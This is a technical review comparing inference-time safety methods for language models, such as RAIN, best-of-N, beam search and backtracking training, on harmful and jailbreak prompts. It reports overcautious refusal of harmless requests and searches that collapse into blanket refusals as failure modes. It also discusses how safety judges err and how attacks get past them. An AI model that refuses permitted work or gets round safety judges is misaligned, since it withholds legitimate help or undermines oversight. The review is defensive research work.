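| Search method | Quality (BLEU) | Sentences where it missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
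|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, keeping 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

If the model gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 60%, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 27,000, so an empty translation with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more likely. Sampling from the model would almost never produce the empty translation, but an exact search for the most probable translation would find it every time.

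Forcing the translations to be longer helped only partly, because the search then favoured texts close to the minimum length. Even a moderately more thorough search can make translations worse. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that quality peaked when beam search kept ten candidates, and that translations became too short when it kept more. Exact search did much better when the score was divided by the length of the text, a common correction, but it still didn't beat ordinary beam search.

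A search for the highest harmlessness score could go wrong in the same way and return an empty response or a refusal to every prompt. Relying more heavily on the score also magnifies its errors. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) analyses a method that multiplies each response's probability by the judge's score raised to a power. If the judge overrates a response by 20%, a power of 1 gives that response 1.2 times the weight it should have, and a power of 10 gives it 6.2 times.

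### Rare strings and common refusals

Most questions in the LLaMA test have many possible harmless responses, so they have little in common with guessing a secret binary string. For such prompts, searching inside the response may save some computation, but it isn't needed to find a harmless one.

Long tasks in which any single mistake is dangerous are much more like the rare string. A large program may need thousands of lines without a security hole, and an agent may take hundreds of actions, any of which could delete the wrong file. A low error rate per step then isn't enough, and resampling the whole output mostly produces a new mistake somewhere else. A detailed answer about a dangerous subject can be just as hard to sample if every paragraph has to be useful without giving away too much, even though a plain refusal would be easy to sample.

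A short response can also be rare, for example when an attacker has worded a prompt so that the model almost never refuses. Checking each sentence then helps only if the model has a fair chance of producing a safe continuation at some point. If it would continue harmfully from every point, going back only produces more harmful text, and a different model or a fixed refusal is better.

Agents pose a further problem because some of their actions can't be undone. Software can erase a generated sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't take back an email an agent has sent, so the judge has to check each action before the agent carries it out.

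## RAIN: searching inside the response with the same judge

RAIN revises a response while generating it, before anyone reads it. It writes a short piece, asks the model whether the text has become harmful, then goes back and tries alternatives, keeping a piece only after comparing it with others. With LLaMA 30B writing and judging the text in both cases, RAIN gave a harmless response to 97% of prompts, compared with 88% when the model picked its favourite from 500 sampled responses.

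### How the search works

RAIN builds a response from pieces a few tokens long. To choose the next piece, it grows a tree of possible continuations. The root is the text it has fixed so far, and each branch adds one piece. Li and colleagues describe the procedure as two loops, one inside the other, which come to these steps:

1. Sample several possible next pieces from the model and attach them to the root as branches.
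2. Starting at the root, follow the most promising branch at each fork until reaching a piece with nothing after it. If all the branches at a fork score badly and resemble one another, sample an extra one.
3. Ask the model whether the text up to this point is harmful, with the answer labels in both orders. The score is between −1 and +1.
4. Average this score into the value of every branch on the path.
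5. Pass a weakened version of the score to similar branches beside the path.
6. Sample several pieces that could come next and attach them to the end of the path.
7. Return to the root and repeat from step 2.
8. After a minimum number of rounds, stop as soon as the most-visited branch at the root has a high enough value, or when the rounds run out. Fix that branch's piece as part of the response and start again from the longer text.

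RAIN can backtrack only while searching for the next piece of the response. Once it has chosen a piece, it never removes it, so a bad choice stays in.

The paper describes that choice in two ways. In its text, RAIN picks a branch at random, with each branch's probability equal to its share of the visits, while in its pseudocode, RAIN takes the most-visited branch. The difference could matter for safety, because if a harmful branch received 10% of the visits, the random version would still choose it one time in ten.

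### Choosing which branch to explore

At each fork, RAIN follows the branch with the highest value of

v + c × p × √(total visits at this fork) / (1 + n)

Here v is the branch's average score so far, p is the probability the model gave to its piece, and n is its number of visits. The second part is a bonus for exploring probable branches with few visits. The constant c sets the size of the bonus, and Li and colleagues used c = 2 throughout. The formula comes from PUCT, an older algorithm for dividing a limited number of tries among options of uncertain quality.

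For the question about a good way to total a car, the ordinary response began "There are many ways to total a car", and RAIN's began "Totaling a car is a serious matter". Suppose the search has made four visits and the three branches at the root look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Piece | Probability | Visits | Value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are many ways" | 0.6 | 3 | −0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
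| "You could" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Totaling a car is" | 0.1 | 1 | +1 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

RAIN would explore "Totaling a car is" next, although the model was six times as likely to write "There are many ways". If the next few verdicts on that branch were bad, its value would fall and RAIN would try "You could" for the first time.

The branch "There are many ways" has a low value even though the words themselves are harmless. A branch's value is the average score of every judged text that begins with it, including longer texts that go on to describe a crash. An opening's value is therefore a rough estimate of how its continuations will score.

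### Passing a verdict to similar branches

If the judge dislikes one opening, it will probably dislike another that means almost the same. RAIN measures how similar two branches are with Sentence-BERT, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When the similarity m is above a threshold, a score r for one branch also changes the value and the visit count of the other:

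new value = (v × n + γ × m × r) / (n + γ × m)

new visits = n + γ × m

The constant γ, which Li and colleagues set to 0.2, makes borrowed verdicts count for less than direct ones, because the similarity measure can be wrong.

Suppose a branch has a value of 0 and one visit, and a similar branch, with m = 0.5, has just received a score of −1. That score counts toward the first branch with a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the first branch's value becomes −0.1/1.1, or about −0.09, and its visit count becomes 1.1. A direct score of −1 would have lowered the value to −0.5.

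The discount works differently for a branch with no visits (n = 0). The formula gives it the full −1, however weak the similarity, because there is no other verdict to average with the borrowed one. The branch then has only 0.1 visits, so a single direct verdict of +1 would raise its value to 0.82, but the search may be slow to visit it.

Li and colleagues write that a model's capacity to align itself is "entirely self-contained". That's true of the verdicts about harm, but RAIN also uses Sentence-BERT, an outside model with its own training data, to share verdicts and to decide when a fork needs another branch.

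### Time, people's ratings and model size

RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation with LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times with LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times with LLaMA-2 70B. Sampling 500 responses takes about 500 times as long as generating one, so on LLaMA 30B RAIN got its better result in less than 1% of the time. Li and colleagues found that the overhead was smaller for larger and safer models, probably because the search for each piece of the response can stop early when the judge scores the most-visited branch highly enough.

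The ten people who checked GPT-4's ratings were graduates in subjects such as computer science and economics, and none were authors of the paper. They saw the responses in shuffled order and were told not to use GPT during the study. According to an earlier version of the paper, at least one person rated each response. If most responses had only one rater, nobody can tell how often two people would have disagreed, which matters because people can interpret "harmful" differently.

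RAIN did little for small models. It left GPT-neo, with 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters, about as harmless as before, and the gains on the 7B models were about five points. It also made small models slightly less helpful, though this loss shrank as model size increased. On LLaMA 30B, Li and colleagues judged RAIN comparable to reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback. Unlike RAIN, those methods need training data, but RAIN takes extra time on every response.

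A film-review test suggests that RAIN's gains don't depend only on model size. The model had to continue the opening of a review so that the result was favourable, and it judged its own text by whether the reviewer liked the film. LLaMA 7B's share of favourable reviews rose from 62.1% to 82.1%. In the harmlessness test, it used the same search and started from nearly the same level, but gained only a quarter as much. The most likely explanation is that a 7B model can recognise praise for a film much better than it can recognise harm, though Li and colleagues didn't measure its accuracy at judging reviews.

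RAIN also helped a model that already had safety training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised the share of LLaMA-2-chat 13B's answers that were both truthful and informative from 68.5% to 72.8%. Li and colleagues also report better resistance to adversarial prompts, but only against fixed attacks, and they make no claim about attacks adapted to RAIN.

### Tests by other researchers

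*DIESEL* compares its own method with RAIN on chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. RAIN took 8.9 times as long as ordinary generation with Mistral, 20 times as long with Llama 3 and 22.6 times as long with Vicuna. These slowdowns are much larger than those in the original paper, and *DIESEL* suggests that this is because chat models write longer responses. Longer responses also slow ordinary generation, so this explanation works only if RAIN's time grows faster than the length of the text. It may well do so, because the model must read everything written so far each time it judges the text. Another possibility is that small models rarely gave their own text a high enough score and so used up all their rounds. Li and colleagues published times only for models with at least 30 billion parameters.

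The safety results were also weaker. *DIESEL* gave harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset to versions of the three models that developers had trained to comply with everything. Every response in the comparison was unsafe without a defence, and 38% to 96% were still unsafe with RAIN, depending on the model and the category of request. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, RAIN did worse in four of the five categories than a reminder in the prompt to be responsible.

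This is a harder test than the original. A model trained to comply may generate few harmless continuations for the search to find, and may also rate the harmful ones as harmless. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, and the people who ran it were promoting a rival method. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the search can make up for a poor model and a poor judge.

The method proposed in *DIESEL* does no searching, yet it left fewer unsafe responses than RAIN in all 15 combinations of model and category. At each token, it takes the five most probable candidates and lowers the scores of those that bring the response closer in meaning to a list of harmful topics. A model with only 24 million parameters measures this closeness. The results can be odd, as when Mistral answered an adversarial request for bomb-making instructions by offering to explain how to build a time machine from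 household items.

*DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes another defence, found that RAIN cut the average success rate of attacks on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B by about two thirds, with few needless refusals. But RAIN added only 24% to the response time, which suggests a far smaller search than the original.

### Abandoning a bad opening early

RAIN's most obvious advantage is that it can drop a bad opening after a few tokens. A response that begins "There are many ways to total a car" will probably go on to list them, and one that begins by saying that totaling a car is a serious matter probably won't.

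Choosing a response piece by piece can reach responses that almost never appear among complete draws, as with the strings of binary digits. If a harmless response requires a one-in-ten branch at each of five successive forks, 500 complete draws would include one only 0.5% of the time. RAIN only has to find a one-in-ten branch five times. If some of the prompts were like this for LLaMA 30B, Li and colleagues were right about the search space for at least those prompts.

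Saving computation alone can't explain RAIN's advantage, though, because the 500 draws took more than 100 times as long as RAIN. Early checking raises the final harmlessness rate only if harmless responses were too rare to appear in 500 draws, or if the model judges unfinished text better than finished responses. The paper doesn't report accuracy on unfinished text separately.

Studies of trained judges disagree about whether they can score unfinished responses accurately. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) reports that reward models remain accurate when a response stops at the end of a complete unit of meaning. Its method accepts or rejects text one such segment at a time. *TreeBoN* (2024) notes that this approach assumes a high-scoring opening leads to a high-scoring response. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, by contrast,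 argues that reward models trained on complete responses are unsuited to scoring partial ones.

These findings are compatible if it matters where the text stops. RAIN's pieces are a fixed number of tokens long, so they can end mid-phrase, where they are hardest to judge. But its judge is a model answering a question in words, and it was never trained on complete responses that could mislead it about partial ones.

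Scoring text as it is written isn't enough to beat best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues compared best-of-N with ARGS and PARGS, two methods that use a trained reward model to guide generation. Among the methods that leave the model unchanged, best-of-N had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, while ARGS and PARGS did poorly on helpfulness. Unlike RAIN, neither ARGS nor PARGS relies on a model's verdicts about its own text, but their results still make it less likely that early checking alone gave RAIN its lead.

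### Averaging verdicts instead of taking the highest

RAIN may also make better use of the same verdicts. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring draw, so one mistakenly high score can be enough to select a harmful one. RAIN averages the scores of many texts that share an opening, so a single mistake has much less effect.

To see how large the difference can be, suppose that 90% of a model's responses to a prompt begin with one opening and are always harmful, while the other 10% begin with another and are always harmless. The model samples 500 responses and judges each one, making independent errors. The software can then return a random response from those the judge accepted, or average the verdicts for each opening and return a response from the opening with the higher average.

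| Accuracy of the judge | Harmless if the software returns a random accepted draw | Harmless if it averages by opening |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 32% | almost 100% |
| 52% | 11% | about 70% |

The draws and the verdicts are the same in both columns. The 81% judge mistakenly passes about 86 of the 450 harmful draws, more than the roughly 41 harmless draws it passes. But the average verdict for the harmful opening is clearly negative, so averaging picks the other opening. Even the 52% judge's verdicts provide some useful information when the software averages this many of them.

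Software could do this without a search by grouping 500 finished responses by how they begin and averaging the verdicts in each group. Real responses don't divide neatly into such groups, and averaging doesn't help if the judge approves of every harmful continuation of some opening.

RAIN took only four times as long as usual, so it can't have averaged hundreds of verdicts at each fork, and a rough calculation suggests that it didn't need to. Each independent verdict multiplies the odds that an accepted response is harmless by some factor. The next table compares that factor with how much RAIN improved the odds, according to GPT-4's ratings. The calculation assumes that all prompts are alike and that the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless text.

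| Model | Odds of a harmless response with RAIN, relative to one draw | Effect of one independent verdict | Verdicts needed to match RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | × 1.25 | × 1.08 | 2.8 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | × 1.50 | × 1.08 | 5.0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | × 5.6 | × 1.56 | 3.9 |
| LLaMA 30B | × 7.0 | × 4.3 | 1.3 |

Combining about five independent verdicts would be enough to match RAIN on any of these models. Combining verdicts could therefore explain all of RAIN's gains, even for LLaMA-2 13B, which judged correctly only 61% of the time.

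However, each of the 500 draws from LLaMA 30B got two verdicts, which should have been more than enough if the errors had been independent. Both verdicts were on the same text with the labels swapped, and a model judging the same text twice tends to repeat its mistakes. RAIN's verdicts are on different continuations, so they may share fewer mistakes, which would explain why the same judge was more useful to RAIN. But the results would look the same if the 500 draws failed on prompts where hardly any draws were harmless, and RAIN found harmless responses to those prompts by choosing text piece by piece.

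### Sharing verdicts, and what the ablation measured

Sharing verdicts between similar branches gives RAIN more information from each judgement. If the judge rejects one way of starting a list of crashes, RAIN can mark down the others before exploring them. But two texts can be similar in wording and topic and still lead to opposite responses. A similarity measure may treat "I can help you with that" and "I can't help you with that" as similar because they differ by only one word, and a bad verdict on the first would then count against the refusal.

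Li and colleagues tested this part of RAIN in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to find out how much they contribute. They attacked LLaMA-2-chat 13B with adversarial prompts and removed three parts one after another, without putting any back:

| Version of RAIN | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19% |
| Without sharing between similar branches | 22% |
| Also without extra branches at poor forks | 25% |
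| Also without the exploration bonus (c = 0) | 27% |

Each removal made the attacks somewhat more successful, which suggests that all three parts help. But even if the test used all of the roughly 500 prompts in AdvBench, its source dataset, each increase would be at most about 1.2 standard errors, assuming the versions are independent. The total rise of eight points would be about three standard errors with 500 prompts, but only 1.4 with 100.

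The order in which the parts were removed also affects the result. The exploration bonus added two points to a version that had already lost the other two parts, and it might add more or less to the complete method.

The ablation directly tests only one of the explanations, the sharing of verdicts, which accounted for three of the eight points. Even the most reduced version still judged unfinished text and averaged scores along the path, so the experiment doesn't show whether early checking or averaging helped more. The table also has no figure for the model without RAIN, so it's unclear how much of the protection came from the parts that remained. Finally, the ablation used a safety-trained model under attack, while the comparison with 500 draws used models without safety training and ordinary sensitive questions.

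### A gain that needs no judgement

RAIN could keep part of its advantage even if the judge's verdicts were worthless. Suppose the judge gave every text a score of 0, as a model that always answered "A" would. Only the exploration bonus would then distinguish the branches, so RAIN would divide its visits roughly in proportion to the probabilities of the pieces. Since RAIN takes the most-visited branch, it would always choose the most probable piece it had sampled.

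The text would be much less random than an ordinary draw. As with a majority vote, each prompt would get its usual kind of response, harmless or harmful, more often. Since most of LLaMA 7B's draws were harmless, the overall harmless rate could easily rise by a few points. This might account for some of the gain on the 7B models, whose verdicts were barely better than chance. This explanation would not apply if RAIN chose randomly by share of visits, as the paper's text describes.

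### Experiments that would separate the explanations

RAIN and the 500 draws differed in when the judge read the text, how many verdicts counted towards each choice, and whether the model's preferred pieces had an advantage. Three experiments on LLaMA 30B, with the original prompts, would vary these factors separately.

- **500 draws with repeated judging.** The model would judge each finished response perhaps 20 times, with the question worded differently each time, and return the response with the highest average. If the harmless rate rose from 88% to nearly 97%, averaging would be enough to explain RAIN's lead. If it didn't rise, people would have to check whether the failed prompts had any harmless draws, because repeated mistakes and missing responses would give the same result.
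- **RAIN judging only finished text.** At the end of each path, the model would write the response through to its end and judge the whole. RAIN would average that score into the branches as usual and discard the extra text. This keeps the tree, the averaging and the piece-by-piece choice. If the rate stayed near 97%, verdicts on unfinished text would be unnecessary except to save time. If it fell, those verdicts would be doing something that verdicts on whole responses can't.
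- **RAIN with random verdicts.** Replacing the judge with a coin flip would measure how much of the gain comes from favouring probable pieces. This would be most informative for the 7B models.

All three would need more prompts than the 202 that Li and colleagues probably used in the original comparison. Distinguishing a rate of 97% from one of 95% by two standard errors takes about 770 prompts for each version.

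## Tree search against best-of-N on harmful requests

RAIN's guided search got safer responses from LLaMA 30B than drawing 500 responses did, and took far less time. But in *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave best-of-N and two well-known tree searches the same amount of computation, and best-of-N protected a model against harmful requests better than either tree search.

### Three methods with the same computation

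The model was Llama 3 8B, which has had safety training. Each request included an attack meant to bypass that training, and the attack succeeded about nine times in ten on the main dataset when there was no defence. The judge was Llama Guard 3 1B, a separate model with about an eighth as many parameters, which Meta trained to recognise unsafe text.

Best-of-N called the judge once for each finished response, while the two tree searches called it during writing. Beam search worked as in the translation experiment, except that it kept the unfinished responses the judge scored highest instead of the most probable ones.

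Monte Carlo tree search explores a tree of continuations much as RAIN does, but it may also extend a new continuation a little before the judge scores it, so that the score reflects the text that follows.

Qiu and colleagues found that with about 90 trillion arithmetic operations (TFLOP) of computation, roughly 50% of attacks succeeded against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

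This first test used only a tenth of the prompts in a dataset called Harmful HEx-PHI. The exact percentages published for it are all multiples of 1/32, so there were probably 32 prompts, and a gap of 20 points is only six or seven of them. But Qiu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the whole dataset and on a second one, giving every method as much computation as best-of-32:

| Method | Successful attacks, Ai2 Refusals | Successful attacks, Harmful HEx-PHI |
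|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-32 | 28.5% | 58.2% |

The order is the same on both datasets. On the 200 prompts of Ai2 Refusals, best-of-32 leads beam search by about 2.8 standard errors. The percentages for Harmful HEx-PHI are consistent with a set of 330 prompts, which would make the lead there nearly five standard errors. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the lead.

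It's less clear how accurate the percentages are. Qiu and colleagues don't name the model that decided whether an attack had succeeded. If it was Llama Guard, all the defences would look better than they were, because each used Llama Guard's scores to select its text.

### What the judge calls cost

Qiu and colleagues attribute tree search's high compute use to the number of judge calls. Suppose beam search keeps eight unfinished responses and tries four next tokens for each. A 32-token response then takes 8 × 4 × 32 = 1,024 calls, while best-of-8 takes eight. Even a small judge uses a lot of compute when it is called that often.

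The computation each call needs depends on how much text the judge has to process. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) points out that if the judge starts from the beginning every time, scoring k candidate tokens at each of m steps means processing on the order of k × m² tokens. With four candidates and 32 steps, that is 2,112 tokens for each response the search keeps. A judge that stores its earlier calculations only has to process each new candidate token, which reduces the total to 128.

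Qiu and colleagues also varied how much each search explored:

| Search | Setting | Computation (TFLOP) | Successful attacks | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2 continuations of each response | 122 | 78.1% | 1.80 |
| Beam search | 4 continuations | 320 | 56.2% | 0.80 |
| Monte Carlo | no steps of looking ahead | 81 | 90.6% | 0.24 |
| Monte Carlo | 2 steps | 87 | 87.5% | 0.16 |

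Trying four continuations instead of two made beam search safer, but took 2.6 times the computation. Best-of-N reached about 50% with only 90 TFLOP. The Monte Carlo rows differ by a single prompt, so we can conclude very little from them.

The last column is a measure that Qiu and colleagues designed themselves:

efficiency = log(limit / computation) / attack success rate

They chose a limit of 500 TFLOP for beam search and 100 for Monte Carlo tree search. With a limit above about 3,800 TFLOP, beam search with four continuations would have scored as more efficient than with two, and the Monte Carlo result reverses at around 700. A defence can also score well by using very little computation, even if it doesn't work. With the limit at 500, one that used 5 TFLOP and stopped no attacks would score 4.6, better than anything in the table. The claim that more exploration makes search less efficient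 therefore depends on the chosen limit, but the comparison at equal computation doesn't.

Judge calls probably aren't the whole explanation. If beam search keeps the same number of unfinished responses, doubling the continuations can at most double its computation, even if the judge accounts for all of it. The total rose 2.6 times, so the larger search must have differed in some other way, perhaps by keeping more responses. The larger search also did no better with 320 TFLOP than best-of-N did with 90. Unless judge calls took up more than about 70% of the 320 TFLOP, the search used more computation for writing alone than best-of-N used in total.

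A second possible cause is that the judge is less reliable on unfinished text. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found this on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Their judge was a model trained to score individual steps of a solution. Its scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% correct answers, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences are too small to be meaningful, but the tree searches generated many more tokens. A search that always extended the highest-scoring unfinished solution got only 46.0% correct.

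The judge's errors on unfinished text hurt beam search more than best-of-N. If the judge overrates one opening, beam search may discard every alternative within a few tokens, leaving only responses that share that opening. Best-of-N avoids this because it draws each of its 32 responses separately from the start.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest that tree search does worse on safety than on reasoning because harmful requests have no fixed answer to take a majority vote on. But best-of-N didn't use a vote either, so this can't explain why it beat tree search. Cinquin and colleagues' results also show that tree search doesn't always win in mathematics.

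### A judge that scores every next token at once

To fix this, Qiu and colleagues keep beam search but change the judge. An ordinary judge takes one text and returns one score, so comparing four possible next tokens requires four calls. Their judge takes an unfinished text and returns a score for every possible next token in one call. In the example with eight unfinished responses, this reduces the number of calls from 1,024 to 256, and considering more tokens at each step adds no calls.

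They trained it to imitate Llama Guard:

1. They took conversations from HH, the Anthropic dataset that also supplied the LLaMA prompts, and had Llama Guard score the text again after each token. This produced 4 million scores.
2. They gave the new judge the text up to some point and compared its score for the token that really came next with Llama Guard's score for the text including that token.
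3. They adjusted the new judge to reduce the square of the difference.

In symbols, the training minimises

(M(s)ₐ − R(sa))²

where s is the unfinished text, a is the token that follows it in the dataset, R(sa) is Llama Guard's score once a is added, and M(s)ₐ is the new judge's prediction. Each training example corrects only one of the many scores the judge produces. Correcting all of them would have meant running Llama Guard on every possible next token, which is the expense the new judge was supposed to avoid.

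Some tokens never occur in the training conversations, so training never corrects their individual scores. Qiu and colleagues bar the search from using these tokens. To keep the text coherent, they also limit it to the most probable tokens that together make up 80% of the model's probability. The new judge imitates Llama Guard fairly closely, with most of its predictions within one point of Llama Guard's scores, which ran from −10 to +10.

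With the same computation as best-of-32, the new search let 17.5% of attacks through on Ai2 Refusals and 40.9% on Harmful HEx-PHI, compared with 28.5% and 58.2% for best-of-32. Getting the success rate down to about 40% in the smaller test took it 60 TFLOP, while the best of the older methods needed about 190. Keeping more unfinished responses helped steadily on Harmful HEx-PHI:

| Unfinished responses kept | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
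|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 82.7% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 49.7% | 38.2% | 33.6% |

So tree search can beat best-of-N at equal computation. The new judge only imitates Llama Guard, so it's unlikely to be more accurate, which supports the view that judge calls limited the older searches. But no experiment changed only the judge. The new search also chose from a wider range of tokens, wrote at least 16 tokens each time and reused stored calculations between responses with the same opening. Qiu and colleagues gave best-of-N the same storage in one comparison but don't mention giving it to the older tree searches.

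The tests also covered only harmful requests, so a search that made the model refuse everything would have got a perfect result. Nobody knows how many answers to ordinary questions this search would spoil. The judge works only with models that divide text into the same tokens.

A few months earlier, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) had presented a judge for general text generation that scores all next tokens at once and is trained explicitly to give the best one the highest score. Judging less often also saves calls. *C-SafeGen* (2026) divides a response into separate claims, has a safety model check each one, and backtracks when the scores for acceptable categories don't exceed those for unacceptable ones by a set margin. A 30-token sentence with one claim then needs one check instead of 30.

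### Why RAIN won and these searches lost

RAIN and the older tree searches differ less in procedure than in their baselines. RAIN's baseline was a model picking among 500 of its own responses, and the model was a mediocre judge. The odds that LLaMA 30B's pick was harmless were only 1.6 times those for a single response. A separate, trained judge made best-of-N a much stronger baseline. Best-of-32 with Llama Guard multiplied the odds of a harmless response by about six on Harmful HEx-PHI.

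However, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search also did worse than RAIN. RAIN multiplied LLaMA 30B's odds of a harmless response by seven, while beam search and Monte Carlo tree search multiplied Llama 3 8B's by 2.8 and 2.3. This comparison is rough because the starting points were so different. RAIN's judge had 30 billion parameters instead of one billion, and it judged pieces of several tokens. RAIN was also tested on ordinary sensitive questions, to which 82% of LLaMA 30B's responses were already harmless, so it could often stop searching early. Under attack, about 90% of Llama 3 8B's responses were harmful, and a search has to explore many bad branches before it finds a good one.

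Differences in how compute is counted don't explain the disagreement. RAIN took about four times as long as generating a single response, so a fair comparison would have been roughly best-of-4. Li and colleagues didn't test that, but to match RAIN, best-of-4 would have had to do much better than sampling 500 responses did. RAIN's advantage at equal compute was probably at least as large as the published one.

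The short responses in the newer test did favour best-of-N. With at most 32 tokens, a late mistake wastes very little good text, so searching within the response has little benefit. The limit also makes it hard to know what would have followed, because a response can refuse in its first sentence and comply later.

### Other comparisons of search and sampling

*STAIR* (2025) compared best-of-N and beam search on a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason about safety before answering. It matched the two methods by the number of reasoning steps the model wrote, so best-of-8 was compared with a beam search that kept two unfinished responses and tried four continuations of each. Both methods raised the model's score on harmful requests with jailbreak attacks by about 0.06, to around 0.94 out of 1. However, the step count excludes judging. For a ten-step response, this beam search needs about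 80 judgements and best-of-8 needs eight, so best-of-N got the same result with less computation overall.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) added a penalty for harm to best-of-N and beam search and found that both were less safe than the search it proposes. According to the paper, best-of-N can't use any signal until a response is complete, and beam search doesn't account for its earlier mistakes. A search that keeps a running total of harm can account for them.

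No 2026 study seems to compare best-of-N with tree search for safety while counting all the computation. A 2026 test by Chittepu and colleagues comes close. Best-of-N beat two methods that steer each token, but it's unclear whether the methods had equal computation. The test also somewhat favoured complete responses, because Chittepu and colleagues calibrated the weight on harm for finished text. They point out that the exact rule for a single token would require adding up all the ways the text could continue. Theory doesn't settle the comparison either. Wachi and colleagues proved that more draws can make best-of-N less safe behind an imperfect filter, but their proof requires independent draws, so it doesn't cover tree search.

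A related comparison did involve methods that took roughly equal time. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) let a small safety-trained model influence the first six tokens of three responses from Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model finished all three, and a judge picked the safest. This took about five times as long as usual, which they describe as comparable to having Llama Guard check the response.

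| | Harmful requests refused, AdvBench | Harmful requests refused, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| Guided opening, then best of 3 | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard check of the response | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.6% |

Checking the finished response stopped more harmful requests than guiding the opening did, but it also blocked more harmless ones. Which method is better depends on how bad a needless refusal is. These figures come from counting standard refusal phrases, so they miss harmless responses that don't refuse.

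Most of the safety gain came from the opening of the response. When Chawla and colleagues dropped the judge and wrote a single response, the model refused harmful requests about as often as before. The judge mainly reduced needless refusals. This suggests that the computationally heavy part of a search may be unnecessary if a lighter method can get the first few tokens right. But a good opening isn't always enough. A mathematics model in the same study began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway, until the safety-trained model influenced 20 tokens instead of six.

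Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) did count the dollar cost of every judge call in their tests on mathematics and code, reported in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. They had GPT-OSS-20B judge its own unfinished solutions every 2,048 tokens, in random groups of four, and drop the worst quarter each time. This beat two other search methods by 10 percentage points on a set of programming problems at similar total cost, but only matched the better of the two on a mathematics competition.

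More judging helped up to a point. Scoring each unfinished solution three times instead of once made the final answers 2 to 6 points more accurate. But in tests on finished solutions, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that 91% to 99% of the ranking errors that remained after extensive judging were consistent mistakes, which repeated judging can't remove. They note that such mistakes are worse in a search, because an error made during writing affects everything that follows instead of a single choice among finished responses.

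### Models that learn to start again

A model can also check its own text as it writes, without a separate judge or tree search. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a special marker when their text became unsafe. The model then starts a new response, and the software deletes everything up to the marker before showing the user the result. The discarded text stays in the model's context during the second attempt, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

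In the first stage of training, the model saw the beginning of an unsafe response and learned to continue with the marker and a safe response. After this stage alone, the Llama model restarted on only 0.2% of the test prompts. In the second stage, the model learned from pairs of responses to prefer restarting over finishing an unsafe response, and to prefer finishing a safe response over abandoning it for an unsafe one. After that, it restarted on about half of the prompts.

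Compared with models trained on the same data without the restarts, the share of unsafe responses on 1,033 harmful requests fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Helpfulness stayed about the same.

Zhang and colleagues also compared restarting with best-of-N. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, 14.4% of the ordinary Llama model's responses were unsafe, compared with 2.8% for the model that could restart. Returning the safer of two responses from the ordinary model still gave worse results than a single response from the restarting model. The single response also took less computation. The model computes the probability of the restart marker whenever it chooses a token, so checking at every token adds no judge calls.

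Restarting wastes some text, and many restarts interrupted text that was safe. On the harmful requests, users would wait about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. Making the marker slightly less likely removed most of the delay with little loss of safety. On ordinary requests, the model almost never restarted.

Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's safety model, both selected the safety training examples and rated the results, so the gains may partly reflect how it classifies harm. The protection also had limits. The success rates of four kinds of attack on the Llama model, including one designed to prevent restarts, fell from 62–85% to 3–37%. When each request was made ten times, the model gave at least one unsafe response to 16% of the requests, compared with 66% for the ordinary model.

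Regenerating a long response from scratch is wasteful when only its last sentence is harmful. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains a model to output the kind of violation and then the number of tokens to erase. The training examples are built from complete safe answers, so the correct point to return to and the text that should follow are known in advance.
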